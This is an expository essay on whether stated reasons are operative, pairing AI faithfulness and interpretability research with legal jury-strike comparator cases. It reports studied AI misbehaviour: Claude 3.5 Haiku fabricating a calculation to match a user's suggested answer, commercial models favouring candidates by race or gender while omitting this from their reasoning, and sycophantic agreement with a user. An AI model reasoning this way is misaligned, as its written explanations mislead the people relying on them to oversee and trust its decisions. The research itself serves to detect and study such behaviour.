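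Toker and colleagues used these effects to grade eight methods of estimating which concepts influence a model. The methods are outside analyses, not the model's own stated reasons. The best method was to find an existing text that had the changed value but was otherwise as similar as possible to the original, as judged by a small model trained on the task. It correctly identified which of two changes had the larger effect about 74 percent of the time. Having a language model edit the text instead was right 49 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

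On an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews, edits by a language model did better than matching. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to that benchmark's reference edits, which people had written. People and models both tend to change as few words as possible, so the benchmark partly rewarded models for editing like people.

This is a reason for caution about any test that relies on model-written edits, but such edits may still be useful for testing a stated reason. Suppose homeless defendants miss court dates because letters don't reach them. Giving a defendant a flat would then also remove some of the missed dates from the file. If the model granted bail, we would know what difference a flat would have made to the defendant, but not whether the model had counted the address or the missed dates. To test an explanation that cites the address, we would want the missed dates to stay.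 When the causes are known, a researcher can generate both versions, one where the missed dates change with the address and one where they stay, and compare them.

GPT-4o's writing style may also differ between the paired texts. If GPT-4o describes a better-educated applicant in more confident prose, the method attributes the effect of that prose to education. Human readers judged that the paired texts differed in only one concept, but they can miss a change of tone that affects a model.

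Toker and colleagues also report that GPT-4o responds little to demographic concepts, probably because of its safety training. This fits the job applications, where changing an applicant's age shifted GPT-4o's predictions by 0.36 on their scale, compared with a true effect of 0.91 in the invented world. But in the data on nurses, changing race shifted its predictions by 0.72, the most of any of the five models and well above the true effect of 0.48.

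### Models whose real reason is known

Measures of faithfulness also need checking, which requires knowing the real reason behind an answer. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava control that reason by editing the information stored in a model. For example, they edit one copy of a model to represent Rihanna as a researcher and another to represent her as a lawyer. When asked whether she is a singer, both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

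A good measure should score the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one. Its diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does so, and guessing gives 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava measured diagnosticity on four tasks with two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table shows five measures that apply to reasoning written before an answer, with their scores on simple factual questions and the mean of all eight scores.

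| Measure | What it does | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Mean of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Early Answering | Cuts the reasoning short | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Adding Mistakes | Inserts errors into the reasoning | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| CC-SHAP | Compares which words influenced the answer and the explanation | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

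The paper's abstract names Filler Tokens as the best measure overall. It had the highest score on factual questions with Qwen, but its mean score was slightly below chance, and with Gemma it usually ranked the wrong explanation higher. Paraphrasing was the most consistent measure. It never beat chance by much, but the margin was statistically significant in five of the eight tests, and no measure beat chance significantly in all eight.

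CC-SHAP has a slightly higher mean because of one score of 0.94, for Gemma on a task about analogies between cities and countries. The edits worked worst on that task. If an edit has worked, the faithful explanation should be less surprising to the model than the unfaithful one. This was nearly always true for the factual questions but true less than half the time for the analogies, perhaps because it is hard to change which city a model gives as the capital of France. CC-SHAP therefore did best on a task where the real reason was not reliably known.

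Zaman and Srivastava also found that continuous measures did much better than yes-or-no versions of the same measures. On Qwen's factual questions, Filler Tokens scored 0.82 in its continuous form and 0.01 in its yes-or-no form. But the reported scores probably treat ties as failures. A yes-or-no measure often gives both explanations the same score, and by the paper's formula a tie should count as half a success. A score near zero would then mean that the measure almost always gave the unfaithful explanation the higher score, which is hard to believe. The yes-or-no versions may therefore be uninformative rather than biased toward unfaithful explanations.

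Zaman and Srivastava compared versions of Qwen with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters and found that, as model size increased, some measures improved on some tasks and got worse on others. They also acknowledge that their method cannot properly check tests that edit the input, such as those that insert a word and check whether the explanation mentions it. Those tests need a new explanation for each edited question, while their method compares two explanations prepared in advance.

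## Changing the model's internal representation of a reason

Editing a case file may change more than the reason under test. In a feature intervention, researchers instead leave the file alone and change how the model processes it. For example, the file still says "no fixed address", but the researchers remove the activity inside the model that represents the missing address and check whether the model still refuses bail. This comes close to removing the weight given to a ground while leaving the fact in place, and no comparable test exists for judges.

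### Finding, removing and replacing activity

As a language model processes a text, it keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Each layer of the model uses these lists to compute new numbers and adds them to the lists. The model computes its answer from the final version.

We can treat such a list as a vector, an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. To find one for the missing address, a researcher runs the model on many files with an address and many without, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts one average from the other. Let *u* be the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, and let *h* be the activations on the file being tested. The dot product *h*·*u*, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how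 far the activations extend in that direction. Subtracting that part gives

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*.

In two dimensions, *h* might be (2, 1) and *u* might be (0.6, 0.8). Then *h*·*u* = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and subtracting 2*u* = (1.2, 1.6) from *h* leaves (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of this vector with *u* is 0, so it has no component in the direction of the missing address. To strengthen the concept instead, the researcher adds a multiple of *u*.

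Zero is not always a neutral value. If files without an address average 3 along this direction and files with one average 1, then 0 is lower than either. The researcher can instead choose the midpoint, *b* = 2, and set the activations to that:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

Researchers can also look for features without choosing a concept first. They train a second network to represent the model's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active on any given text. They label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and can then suppress or amplify it.

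Researchers can also patch in activity from another run, which doesn't require a direction or a label. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives a grammatical example. The researcher records one component's activity while the model reads "The managers" and inserts it while the model reads "The manager". If the model now tends to continue with "are" instead of "is", that component carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural. With a bail file, the recorded activity would come from a copy in which the defendant has an address.

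### Testing the concepts that an explanation cites

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) uses interventions of this kind to grade explanations. A second model lists the concepts that an explanation presents as important, and the researchers test each one inside the original model. The explanation's score is the share of concepts that pass. The machine-learning conference ICML accepted the paper in 2026.

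In one task, four models sorted contract clauses into four types. A model might explain that a clause concerns termination because it sets a notice period. The researchers computed a direction for "notice periods" from the difference between averages, subtracted it in steps of a tenth up to its full length, and fitted a line to the probability of the model's original answer. A concept should count as a faithful reason if removing it makes that answer less likely. Under the paper's formula, a concept counts as faithful if the slope is positive, which would mean that removing it makes the answer more likely. This is probably a mistake, because "companies" is classed in the results as an unfaithful reason for labeling a news story world news, which fits the first rule.

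| Model | Clauses sorted correctly | Cited concepts that passed, correct answers | Cited concepts that passed, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 40% | 59% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 58% | 53% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 83% | 95% | 84% |

Even when the Gemma models answered correctly, over 40 percent of the concepts they cited had no detectable influence in the expected direction. Larger models did not score consistently higher. On a second task, sorting news stories, the 9B model's score on questions it answered correctly rose to 96 percent, so a model's score on one kind of question does not reliably predict its score on another.

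The score covers only the concepts that an explanation cites, so it does not penalise omissions. The researchers could also test only concepts that were on a prepared list and detectable in the model's activations. Because they removed concepts one at a time, a cited concept could appear to have no effect when the verdict was overdetermined.

For questions that take two steps, Bhan and colleagues read the model's activations but did not change them. Asked for the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model might answer Sweden and explain that Ingmar Bergman directed it. The researchers checked whether they could decode Bergman's name from the model's earlier layers. When the answer was correct, they could decode the step named in the explanation in 48 to 69 percent of cases, depending on the model.

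This can catch errors that an input edit would miss. A model correctly named the father of Carol Chomsky's husband, but its explanation gave the husband as Morris Halle instead of Noam Chomsky. An insertion test would have passed the explanation because it mentioned the inserted word "spouse", but the activations did not contain Halle's name. But finding a name in the activations does not show that the model used it. A model that has read "no fixed address" will probably represent the missing address somewhere, whether or not that representation affects the verdict.

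To show that a model used a step in its reasoning, researchers have to change that step. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. When the researchers suppressed its features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered Sacramento.

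### A calculation made to fit the answer

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a case in which the model's written reasoning was misleading. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude 3.5 Haiku cannot compute such a cosine directly, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which times 5 gives exactly 4.

To find out where the 0.8 came from, the researchers built a more interpretable imitation of the model out of 30 million features. They traced which features contributed to the answer and which fed into those. The tracing suggested that the model had combined the user's 4 with the coming multiplication by 5 and worked backwards to 0.8. To test this, they suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" in the original model, and the answer moved away from 0.8.

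They also varied the user's suggested answer, and the model's reasoning consistently ended at that answer. When the problem required the square root of 0.64 instead, the model always correctly found that the root of 64 is 8, regardless of the suggestion. Varying the suggestion, an ordinary input edit, already shows that the suggestion mattered. The internal tests also show that it determined an intermediate step, which the model then presented as a calculation leading to the answer. Similarly, a judge might decide to refuse bail and then pick a risk score high enough to require it.

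The tracing gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and it does not show why the model attended to the user's suggestion. The researchers also chose an artificial problem and already had a clear guess about the result, so this example is a weaker test of whether the method could find an influence that nobody suspected.

*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports evidence that models often determine their answer before they write any reasoning. In those cases, writing the reasoning did not produce the answer. But the consideration the model later writes down may still have influenced the answer, just as a reason in a judge's written opinion may have influenced the judge's initial hunch.

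### Hiring decisions that depended on race and gender

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide which job candidates to interview. They took real résumés from IT workers, changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and instructed the models in four different ways not to discriminate. With little other context, the racial gap in interview rates was about 2 percentage points or less in four openly available models. When they added Meta's name, location and company culture to the instructions, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

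Commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, but returned when the instructions limited acceptances to the top 10 percent of candidates. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the reasoning. In a further test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or gender, and it never acknowledged either factor in its reasoning.

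Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of artificial texts to find directions for race and gender. They set the activations to the midpoint along both directions, at every layer and every position in the text. The gaps in the open models usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5.

This is stronger evidence than a single changed verdict. The researchers compared the same résumé under different names with the intervention in place, so any general harm to the model's judgment would affect both versions. A model that rejected everyone would also show no gap between names, but in the settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 percent. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

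The intervention also helps with the isolation problem. In another test, the researchers left out the names and added membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college such as Howard or from a mostly white one such as Georgetown. The models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges. A college may indicate prestige or region as well as race, so the edit alone does not show which mattered. But the race direction came from texts unrelated to colleges, and neutralising it greatly reduced the gap. Karvonen and Marks consider this their strongest evidence that the models were responding to race, though they accept that it does not rule out every other explanation.

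However, the reasoning came from commercial models, while the interventions required open ones. The study therefore does not show that a race direction drove the decisions of the same models whose reasoning left race out. That is plausible, since both groups of models showed the same pattern of bias. Such interventions are not always as effective. Nguyen and Tan had earlier removed a racial component from two small models, but this reduced bias by only about half and worked poorly when the wording of the task changed.

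### When a changed verdict is misleading

A direction found by comparing averages captures everything that differs between the two groups of texts. If defendants without an address had also missed more court dates, removing the direction for "no fixed address" would also remove part of the model's representation of missed dates. This is the same confounding that makes real defendants hard to compare. Using pairs of files that differ only in the address would reduce the problem, but the model might still represent a defendant without an address as poor, and the direction would include that too.

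The labels on sparse features are also uncertain, because people assign them after looking at examples. Lindsey and colleagues describe their short labels as very rough. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. They interpret this as each layer adding candidate features and the next removing the unsuitable ones. If so, a feature active at one layer may be gone by the next. They suggest this helps explain why feature descriptions are often unspecific and why researchers have to amplify features so much to change a model's behaviour.

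Strong interventions also do more than remove a reason. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a feature, they set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Doing the same to "no fixed address" might be like giving the model overwhelming evidence that the defendant is settled in the town. A model that gave no weight to the missing address might still respond to such evidence.

Patching can mislead in a similar way. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes earlier work in which inserted activity changed a model's behaviour through a direction that the model does not normally use. The result passed the usual checks, but it showed only that the direction could influence the answer, not that it had done so in the original run.

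Finally, the intervention may damage the model. Karvonen and Marks first tried setting the race and gender directions to zero, but the Gemma 3 models could no longer give valid answers, which is partly why they chose the midpoint instead. Milder damage could change a bail verdict while the output still looks normal. Removing a random direction by the same amount serves as the equivalent of a placebo edit. If that changes the verdict about as often, the original result is little evidence that the missing address affected the verdict.

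### When other components compensate

An unchanged verdict can be just as misleading, because a model can compensate for a disabled part, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one of a language model's attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, another layer compensated.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) gives a well-studied example from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The model reads that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a drink to someone, and it must name the recipient. Three components, called attention heads, help produce "Mary". The model scores "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John". Disabling all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Disabling both groups together does 1.9 times the combined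 damage of disabling each separately. A researcher who disabled only the first three heads would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

Mueller argues that this is a general weakness of counterfactual tests on neural networks. Suppose two neurons both activate a third, whose activation cannot go above 100, and either one alone brings it to 95. Removing one lowers the third neuron's activation by only 5, so a search that removes one component at a time may discard both. Backup components cause a related problem, because they have no visible effect until the researcher disables the components they replace. Testing every combination of components would solve this, but there are far too many.

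He recommends adding activity as well as removing it. In the bail example, the researcher would also insert the activity for "no fixed address" into a file that gives an address, and see whether the model refuses bail. This can reveal a reason that removal misses. But a backup reason would also pass this test, because it can produce a refusal even if it played no part in the original one.

Mueller also noted that nobody had yet shown true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Usually, each component adds a measurable amount to the result, so removing it has some effect. He was unsure how far his argument applies to methods that erase a whole concept, which can avoid part of the problem. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that disabling single units made almost no difference to a model's predictions, because training had spread each feature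 over many units. It recommends removing directions instead, which removes a feature from all of its units at once.

That helps when many components carry the same reason, but not when a verdict has two sufficient grounds, because completely erasing the missing address still leaves the threat to a witness. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that every method based on intervention must deal with overdetermination, and finds no obstacle in principle to interpreting models. That is a reasonable defence of the field, but a researcher whose intervention leaves a verdict unchanged still has to find out what else could have produced it.

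### What counts as removing a component

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that components switch on to replace a missing one. They had four open models judge statements as true or false, using pairs that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a range of values, or doses. A dose of λ = 1 is the normal activity, λ = −1 is the activity on the opposite statement, and λ = 0 is the midpoint. Within this range, a later component's contribution to the verdict was close to a straight line:

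*E* = *a* + *γλ*.

Suppose *a* = 1 and *γ* = −3. At the normal dose, the later component contributes −2, so it opposes the verdict. At the midpoint it contributes 1, and at the opposite dose it contributes 4. A researcher who compared only the normal run with one of the others would see what looked like compensation for the change, though the component followed the same rule in all three runs. Of the 81 later components that the researchers tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

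Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task, with a one-word answer, and had selected components associated with words for truth and falsity. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the task with Mary and John followed the rule, so another mechanism may be at work in the other three. Gong and colleagues still describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. On either account, removing one component can understate its importance.

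The work on doses also shows that "removing" a component can mean different things. Setting a neuron to zero or replacing its activity with an average gives a different dose in each case. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that setting neurons to zero and substituting activity from other texts gave completely conflicting results about the same neurons. Researchers who test a stated reason should therefore say what their replacement value represents. Karvonen and Marks's midpoint represents a candidate whose race the model cannot tell. Bhan and colleagues' full subtraction turns the representation of an average text with the concept into that of an average text without it.

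### Finding the backup and holding it still

If self-repair may be hiding an effect, researchers can look for the backup components. Gong and colleagues measure how much disabling each component changes the model's output, first in the intact model and then with the main components disabled. They rank the components by how much this effect grows. Given a random pair of one of the eight known backup heads and one other head, their method ranks the backup higher about 94 percent of the time, compared with about 67 percent for the best method that examined only the intact model. They also prove that single-component measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

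Once researchers have identified the backup components, they can hold them at their normal activity while disabling the main ones. When Gong and colleagues did this with the heads their method had picked out, the margin in favour of "Mary" fell sharply. The Halpern-Pearl test uses the same logic, changing one factor while holding others at their actual values.

A researcher studying a bail refusal could remove the activity for "no fixed address" while keeping the activity for the threat to a witness as it was in the original run. If the threat had played no part in that run, the model should now grant bail, even though removing the address alone did not change the verdict. If the model had relied on both grounds from the start, it would still refuse, and the researcher would have to remove both to change the verdict.

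## Checking a stated reason against other cases

The tests described so far alter the case or the way a model processes it. We can also test a stated reason by looking at other cases where it applies. If a judge refuses a defendant bail and gives the lack of a fixed address as the reason, we can check whether the same judge also refuses bail to other defendants who have no fixed address.

### What a reason implies about other cases

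This test works because a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer made this point in a 1995 article, *Giving Reasons*, and again in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). A doctor who prescribes a statin because a patient has high cholesterol implies that similar patients should have one too, unless something outweighs that reason. Citing "no fixed address" as a reason likewise implies something about every defendant without one.

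Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, because people expect a court to follow the same reason later. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court barred state courts from enforcing private agreements that restricted home ownership by race. The equal protection guarantee binds only the state, but the Court reasoned that private discrimination becomes state action when courts enforce it. The same reasoning would cover a will with a racial condition, or an owner who has demonstrators removed as trespassers out of racial hostility. In later cases, the Court was not willing to apply its reasoning that broadly. Schauer writes that a record like this suggests a court did not take its own reason very seriously.

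Schauer points out in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* that any two cases are alike in some respects and different in others, so the rule that courts should treat like cases alike gives almost no guidance until someone specifies which respects count. A stated reason specifies this. A judge who cites a missing address, for example, has named the feature that should make another case similar, so any other case with a missing address is a comparator.

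Suppose the judge releases a second defendant who also has no address. The missing address was then not enough for a refusal by itself, but it may still have made the difference in the first case. The second defendant might have a job and a sister in town, and the first might have neither. A comparator shows only that something else must differ between the two cases, and we have to find out what that is to answer the but-for question. The stated reason remains credible if the judge can point to the job and the sister, but it becomes doubtful if the only obvious difference is that the first defendant is foreign.

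Consistent treatment does not prove that a stated reason was operative. A judge who refuses bail to everyone will refuse it to every defendant without an address, even if the lack of an address never affects the decision. Judges can also avoid the test by giving reasons that imply very little about other cases. For example, no other case could contradict a refusal of bail "in all the circumstances". Schauer notes that courts sometimes keep their reasons narrow to preserve their freedom in later cases.

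### Comparing jurors who share the stated reason

American courts use comparators most systematically in jury selection. Lawyers on each side may use peremptory strikes to remove a limited number of prospective jurors without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the prosecutor had struck all four black people on the panel, and an all-white jury then convicted James Batson, a black man, of burglary. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not strike jurors because of their race.

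The decision created a three-step procedure, which Offit (2022) summarises. The side that objects to a strike first has to present enough evidence to suggest discrimination. The other side then offers a neutral explanation, and the judge decides whether the strike was discriminatory. The second step is easy to pass because, as Morrison notes in *Negotiating peremptory challenges*, the explanation does not have to be persuasive or even plausible. The judge therefore has to decide at the third step whether the stated reason was the operative one, usually with little evidence except the lawyer's word.

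*Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005) gave judges a better method, which was to compare the people prosecutors struck with those they accepted. At a 1986 murder trial in Dallas, prosecutors had struck 10 of the 11 eligible black members of the panel. One of the 10, Billy Jean Fields, strongly supported the death penalty. The prosecutor said he had struck Fields for being unwilling to impose it on anyone who might be rehabilitated. But Fields had said he could impose it whether or not rehabilitation was possible. The prosecution had accepted white panel members who did express such doubts. When the defence pointed out the misstatement, the prosecutor cited a conviction of Fields's brother instead.

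The Supreme Court compared the struck jurors with white jurors whom the prosecution had kept. It held that if the stated reason applies just as well to an otherwise similar person who was allowed to serve, that is evidence of discrimination. It also refused to let a strike stand on a better reason that a judge could think of later. Such a reason might justify the strike, but it would not show why the prosecutor made it.

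In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), documents supported the comparison. Prosecutors in Georgia had struck all four black prospective jurors available at Timothy Foster's murder trial in 1987. They said they struck one of them, Marilyn Garrett, because she was divorced and too young. She was 34, but the prosecution had accepted eight white prospective jurors under 36, including a 21-year-old who served, and three of the four divorced white prospective jurors.

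Nearly two decades after the trial, Foster's lawyers obtained the prosecution's file. In its lists, someone had highlighted the names of black prospective jurors in green. The prosecutor had told the trial court that striking Garrett was a last-minute decision, but her name was on a list headed "definite NO's". Few defendants ever see evidence like this, written before prosecutors had to justify their strikes. Without the file, the Court would have had only the comparisons and the prosecutor's account of them. Even when judges find a pretext, they are reluctant to put the juror back, according to Above the Law's *Don't Strike That Juror* (2016).

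In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the same prosecutor had tried a man six times for four murders at a furniture store. At the sixth trial, the prosecutor struck five of six black prospective jurors. His stated reasons for striking Carolyn Wright included that she knew several defence witnesses and had worked at the same Walmart as the defendant's father. But the town was small, and white jurors he accepted also knew many people involved in the case. Some had served members of the defendant's family at a bank.

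The prosecutor had hardly asked the white jurors about these connections. He put a total of 145 questions to the five black prospective jurors he struck and 12 to the 11 white jurors who served. Unequal questioning can hide a comparator, because the stated reason will not appear to apply to a white juror if nobody asks him about it. The Court treated the imbalance as further evidence of discrimination.

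### The objection that no two jurors match

Clarence Thomas, who dissented in both *Miller-El* and *Flowers*, argued that two jurors are comparable only if all the reasons the prosecutor gave apply to both. This is reasonable in principle, because a prosecutor might accept one juror who knows a witness and another who has a relative in prison, but not a juror to whom both apply.

The majority in *Miller-El* answered that potential jurors "are not products of a set of cookie cutters", and that requiring an identical white juror would make *Batson* unworkable. In *Flowers* the Court repeated that a defendant does not need an exact match. If an exact match were required, a prosecutor could defeat almost any comparison by giving more reasons. With eight reasons, each of which applies to half the panel independently of the others, only one person in 2⁸ = 256 would share all eight.

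Some uncertainty remains, though, because the furniture store had once sued Wright over a debt, which was not true of any accepted white juror. Thomas thought this mattered a great deal. The majority replied that the state had not relied on the lawsuit alone. That is fair as a matter of law, but the lawsuit could still have been decisive for a prosecutor who was also worried about her acquaintances. A partial match reduces confidence in a stated reason less when the unmatched features are important.

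The Court could also look beyond Wright to all six trials, in which the prosecutor had struck 41 of the 42 black prospective jurors he could have struck. Suppose, generously, that lawful reasons would have led him to strike 80 percent of them. If the strikes were independent, the chance of his striking 41 or more would be about 1 in 1,000. This pattern makes it hard to believe that race played no part, though it does not show which individual strikes depended on race.

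Grosso and O'Brien (2012) found that, over two decades of capital cases in North Carolina, prosecutors struck eligible black members of the panel at about 2.5 times the rate for others. The American Statistical Association's *Batson's Blind Spot* describes an analysis that adjusts for jurors' recorded characteristics. The racial gap in strikes was most strongly associated with two of these, knowing the defendant and having a friend or relative who had been accused of a crime. Prosecutors can cite either as a neutral reason for a strike, but they seem to act on them more often when the juror is black, which is the same inconsistency as in *Flowers* on a larger scale. The data may omit relevant differences, such as how well each juror knew the defendant.

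Some stated reasons cannot be checked against other cases. In *Batson*, Thurgood Marshall warned that a prosecutor's unconscious racism could make a black juror seem "sullen" or "distant" when a white juror who behaved the same way would not. The prosecutor would report this impression sincerely. Transcripts do not record facial expressions, so a later court cannot tell whether an equally sullen white juror was allowed to serve.

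### The same two jurors with their races swapped

An experiment can supply the exact match that courts lack. Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, asked college students, law students and practising attorneys to act as the prosecutor in an invented robbery and assault case. The defendant was black, and the prosecution relied heavily on DNA evidence. Participants had to use their one remaining strike on one of two prospective jurors. One was a journalist who had written about police misconduct, and the other was sceptical about statistics and unfamiliar with science. For some participants the journalist was black and the sceptic white, and for others the reverse.

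| | Journalist struck | Sceptic struck |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist black, sceptic white | 77% | 23% |
| Journalist white, sceptic black | 53% | 47% |

Morrison reports the two differences separately, but they are the same 24-point effect, because each participant had to strike exactly one of the two jurors. Nothing else about the jurors changed. Yet 96 percent of participants gave either the journalist's familiarity with police misconduct or the other juror's scepticism about statistics as their main justification.

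The justifications also changed with the jurors' races. In *On Race, Judgment, and Ideology* (2007), Sommers writes that participants named familiarity with corruption as their main concern when the journalist was black, but that attitudes to science became more important when the sceptic was black. These justifications fail to generalise, since someone who strikes the journalist because articles about police misconduct are more worrying than doubts about statistics is committed to that ranking whatever the jurors' races.

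Each participant saw only one version, so the experiment shows inconsistency between groups but not within any individual. Many of those who struck the black journalist would also have struck him if he had been white. The stated reasons may still have influenced the decisions. Race may have changed how threatening the articles seemed, just as the general's character may have changed how persuasive the American judges found his legal argument. Participants could then have acted on the reason they gave without noticing that race had given it more weight.

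Sommers argues that we learn so little from denials of bias because neutral justifications are easy to find. People will deny that race influenced them whether or not it did, often sincerely. He thinks it is more useful to look at how the same person treated others of a different race, and at patterns across many decisions. He also thinks the ease of finding neutral justifications helps explain why trial judges reject so few strikes.

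### Can an explanation predict the next answer?

With language models, researchers can create as many comparators as they like. They show an observer a model's answer and explanation, and ask the observer to predict how the model will answer an altered question. If the explanation improves the predictions, it has counterfactual simulatability. The observer may be a person or another language model. The gain from the explanation is

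gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

The second term matters because observers can often guess a model's answers without any help.

Yanda Chen and colleagues applied this idea to large language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will infer that it would also say that penguins can fly. If it then says that penguins cannot, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, whether or not it is true of birds. Chen and colleagues found that explanations from the models of the time often led to wrong predictions. Explanations that people found more plausible did not lead to better predictions, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the models easier to predict.

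Later work, such as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, has been more encouraging. Researchers have since tried to train models to give explanations that further improve an observer's predictions.

### Rewarding explanations that predict well

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models on this measure. In their first setting, a question contains a planted hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one of the two answers. After the model reasons and answers, an observer model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first model would answer without the hint.

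If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to say that the hint influenced it. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads the observer to the right prediction. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely. It also discourages the model from crediting a hint that had no influence, because the observer would then predict a change that does not happen.

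Plain accuracy would be a poor score here. The hints used in training changed about 35 percent of the answers that gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, gave to one set of exam questions. An observer who always said that the hint made no difference would be right 65 percent of the time. Hase and Potts therefore combined two rates:

score = √(share of influential hints detected × share of uninfluential hints correctly dismissed).

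The observer who never detects anything gets √(0 × 1) = 0.

Training raised the score by about 35 points in the paper's main result, and by 31 to 48 points across four types of task. Predictions from the answer alone hardly improved, so the gain came from the reasoning. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and the user adds that he thinks it was not. Before training, the model called the matter minor and agreed with him. Afterwards, it argued that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, wrote that it would adjust its answer to the user's perspective, and still agreed with him. The model was still sycophantic, but a reader could now tell from its reasoning. When the user's opinion was left out, the model said she was in the wrong.

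The second setting used ordinary related questions instead of hints. A model rewrote each question, for example by asking for the least of something instead of the most. Here training improved the observer's accuracy by only about 2 points.

Hase and Potts trained separate models for the two settings and measured success differently in each, so the difference between 35 points in the laboratory and 2 outside it is not a drop in any one model's performance. On ordinary questions, the observer was also right roughly three quarters of the time before training, which left less room for improvement. Both facts weaken the comparison, which Karvonen and colleagues cite as a sign that results with hints may overstate general performance. The results do suggest that it is much easier to teach a model to report a known kind of influence than to explain itself in general, and Hase and Potts saw no transfer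 from one setting to the other.

Even the 2 points came from better reasoning on only two of the four tasks, where the advantage of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3 points. On the other two, the model's answers became easier to predict with or without the reasoning.

Surprisingly, the method also worked much less well for hints against an answer than for hints in favour of one. Training raised the score from 53 to 57 for hints against, compared with 34 to 72 for hints in favour. A bail model trained this way might learn to report that a police officer's recommendation had led it to refuse bail, but still not mention a note warning it against release on conditions.

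### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

The investigation of Gemma's error about the randomNum function came from a system called CHIVE, which Karvonen and colleagues built to collect explanations and altered cases for behaviour that occurs in ordinary use. The system has four steps:

1. It gives a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collects 30 responses to each.
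2. A stronger model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that can detect it in a single response.
3. The stronger model proposes causes, edits the prompt to test them, and collects new responses. A separate model answers the fixed question for each one.
4. Another judge model scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and the system discards weakly supported investigations.

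Setting the question before running the experiments keeps the investigator from redefining the behaviour to fit its theory. An investigation costs about one or two dollars.

The function that Gemma got wrong multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down, and adds its second input. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The inputs were originally named "max" and "min", and renaming them almost eliminated the error.

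That edit shows that the names mattered, but not why. The proposed explanation was that names suggesting a range mislead the model. The investigator tested this on names that were not in the prompt. "Upper" and "lower", which suggest a range, also produced the error, while "multiplier" and "offset", which don't, suppressed it. This check is like looking at how a judge ruled on other defendants, and it supports the explanation better than the original edit alone.

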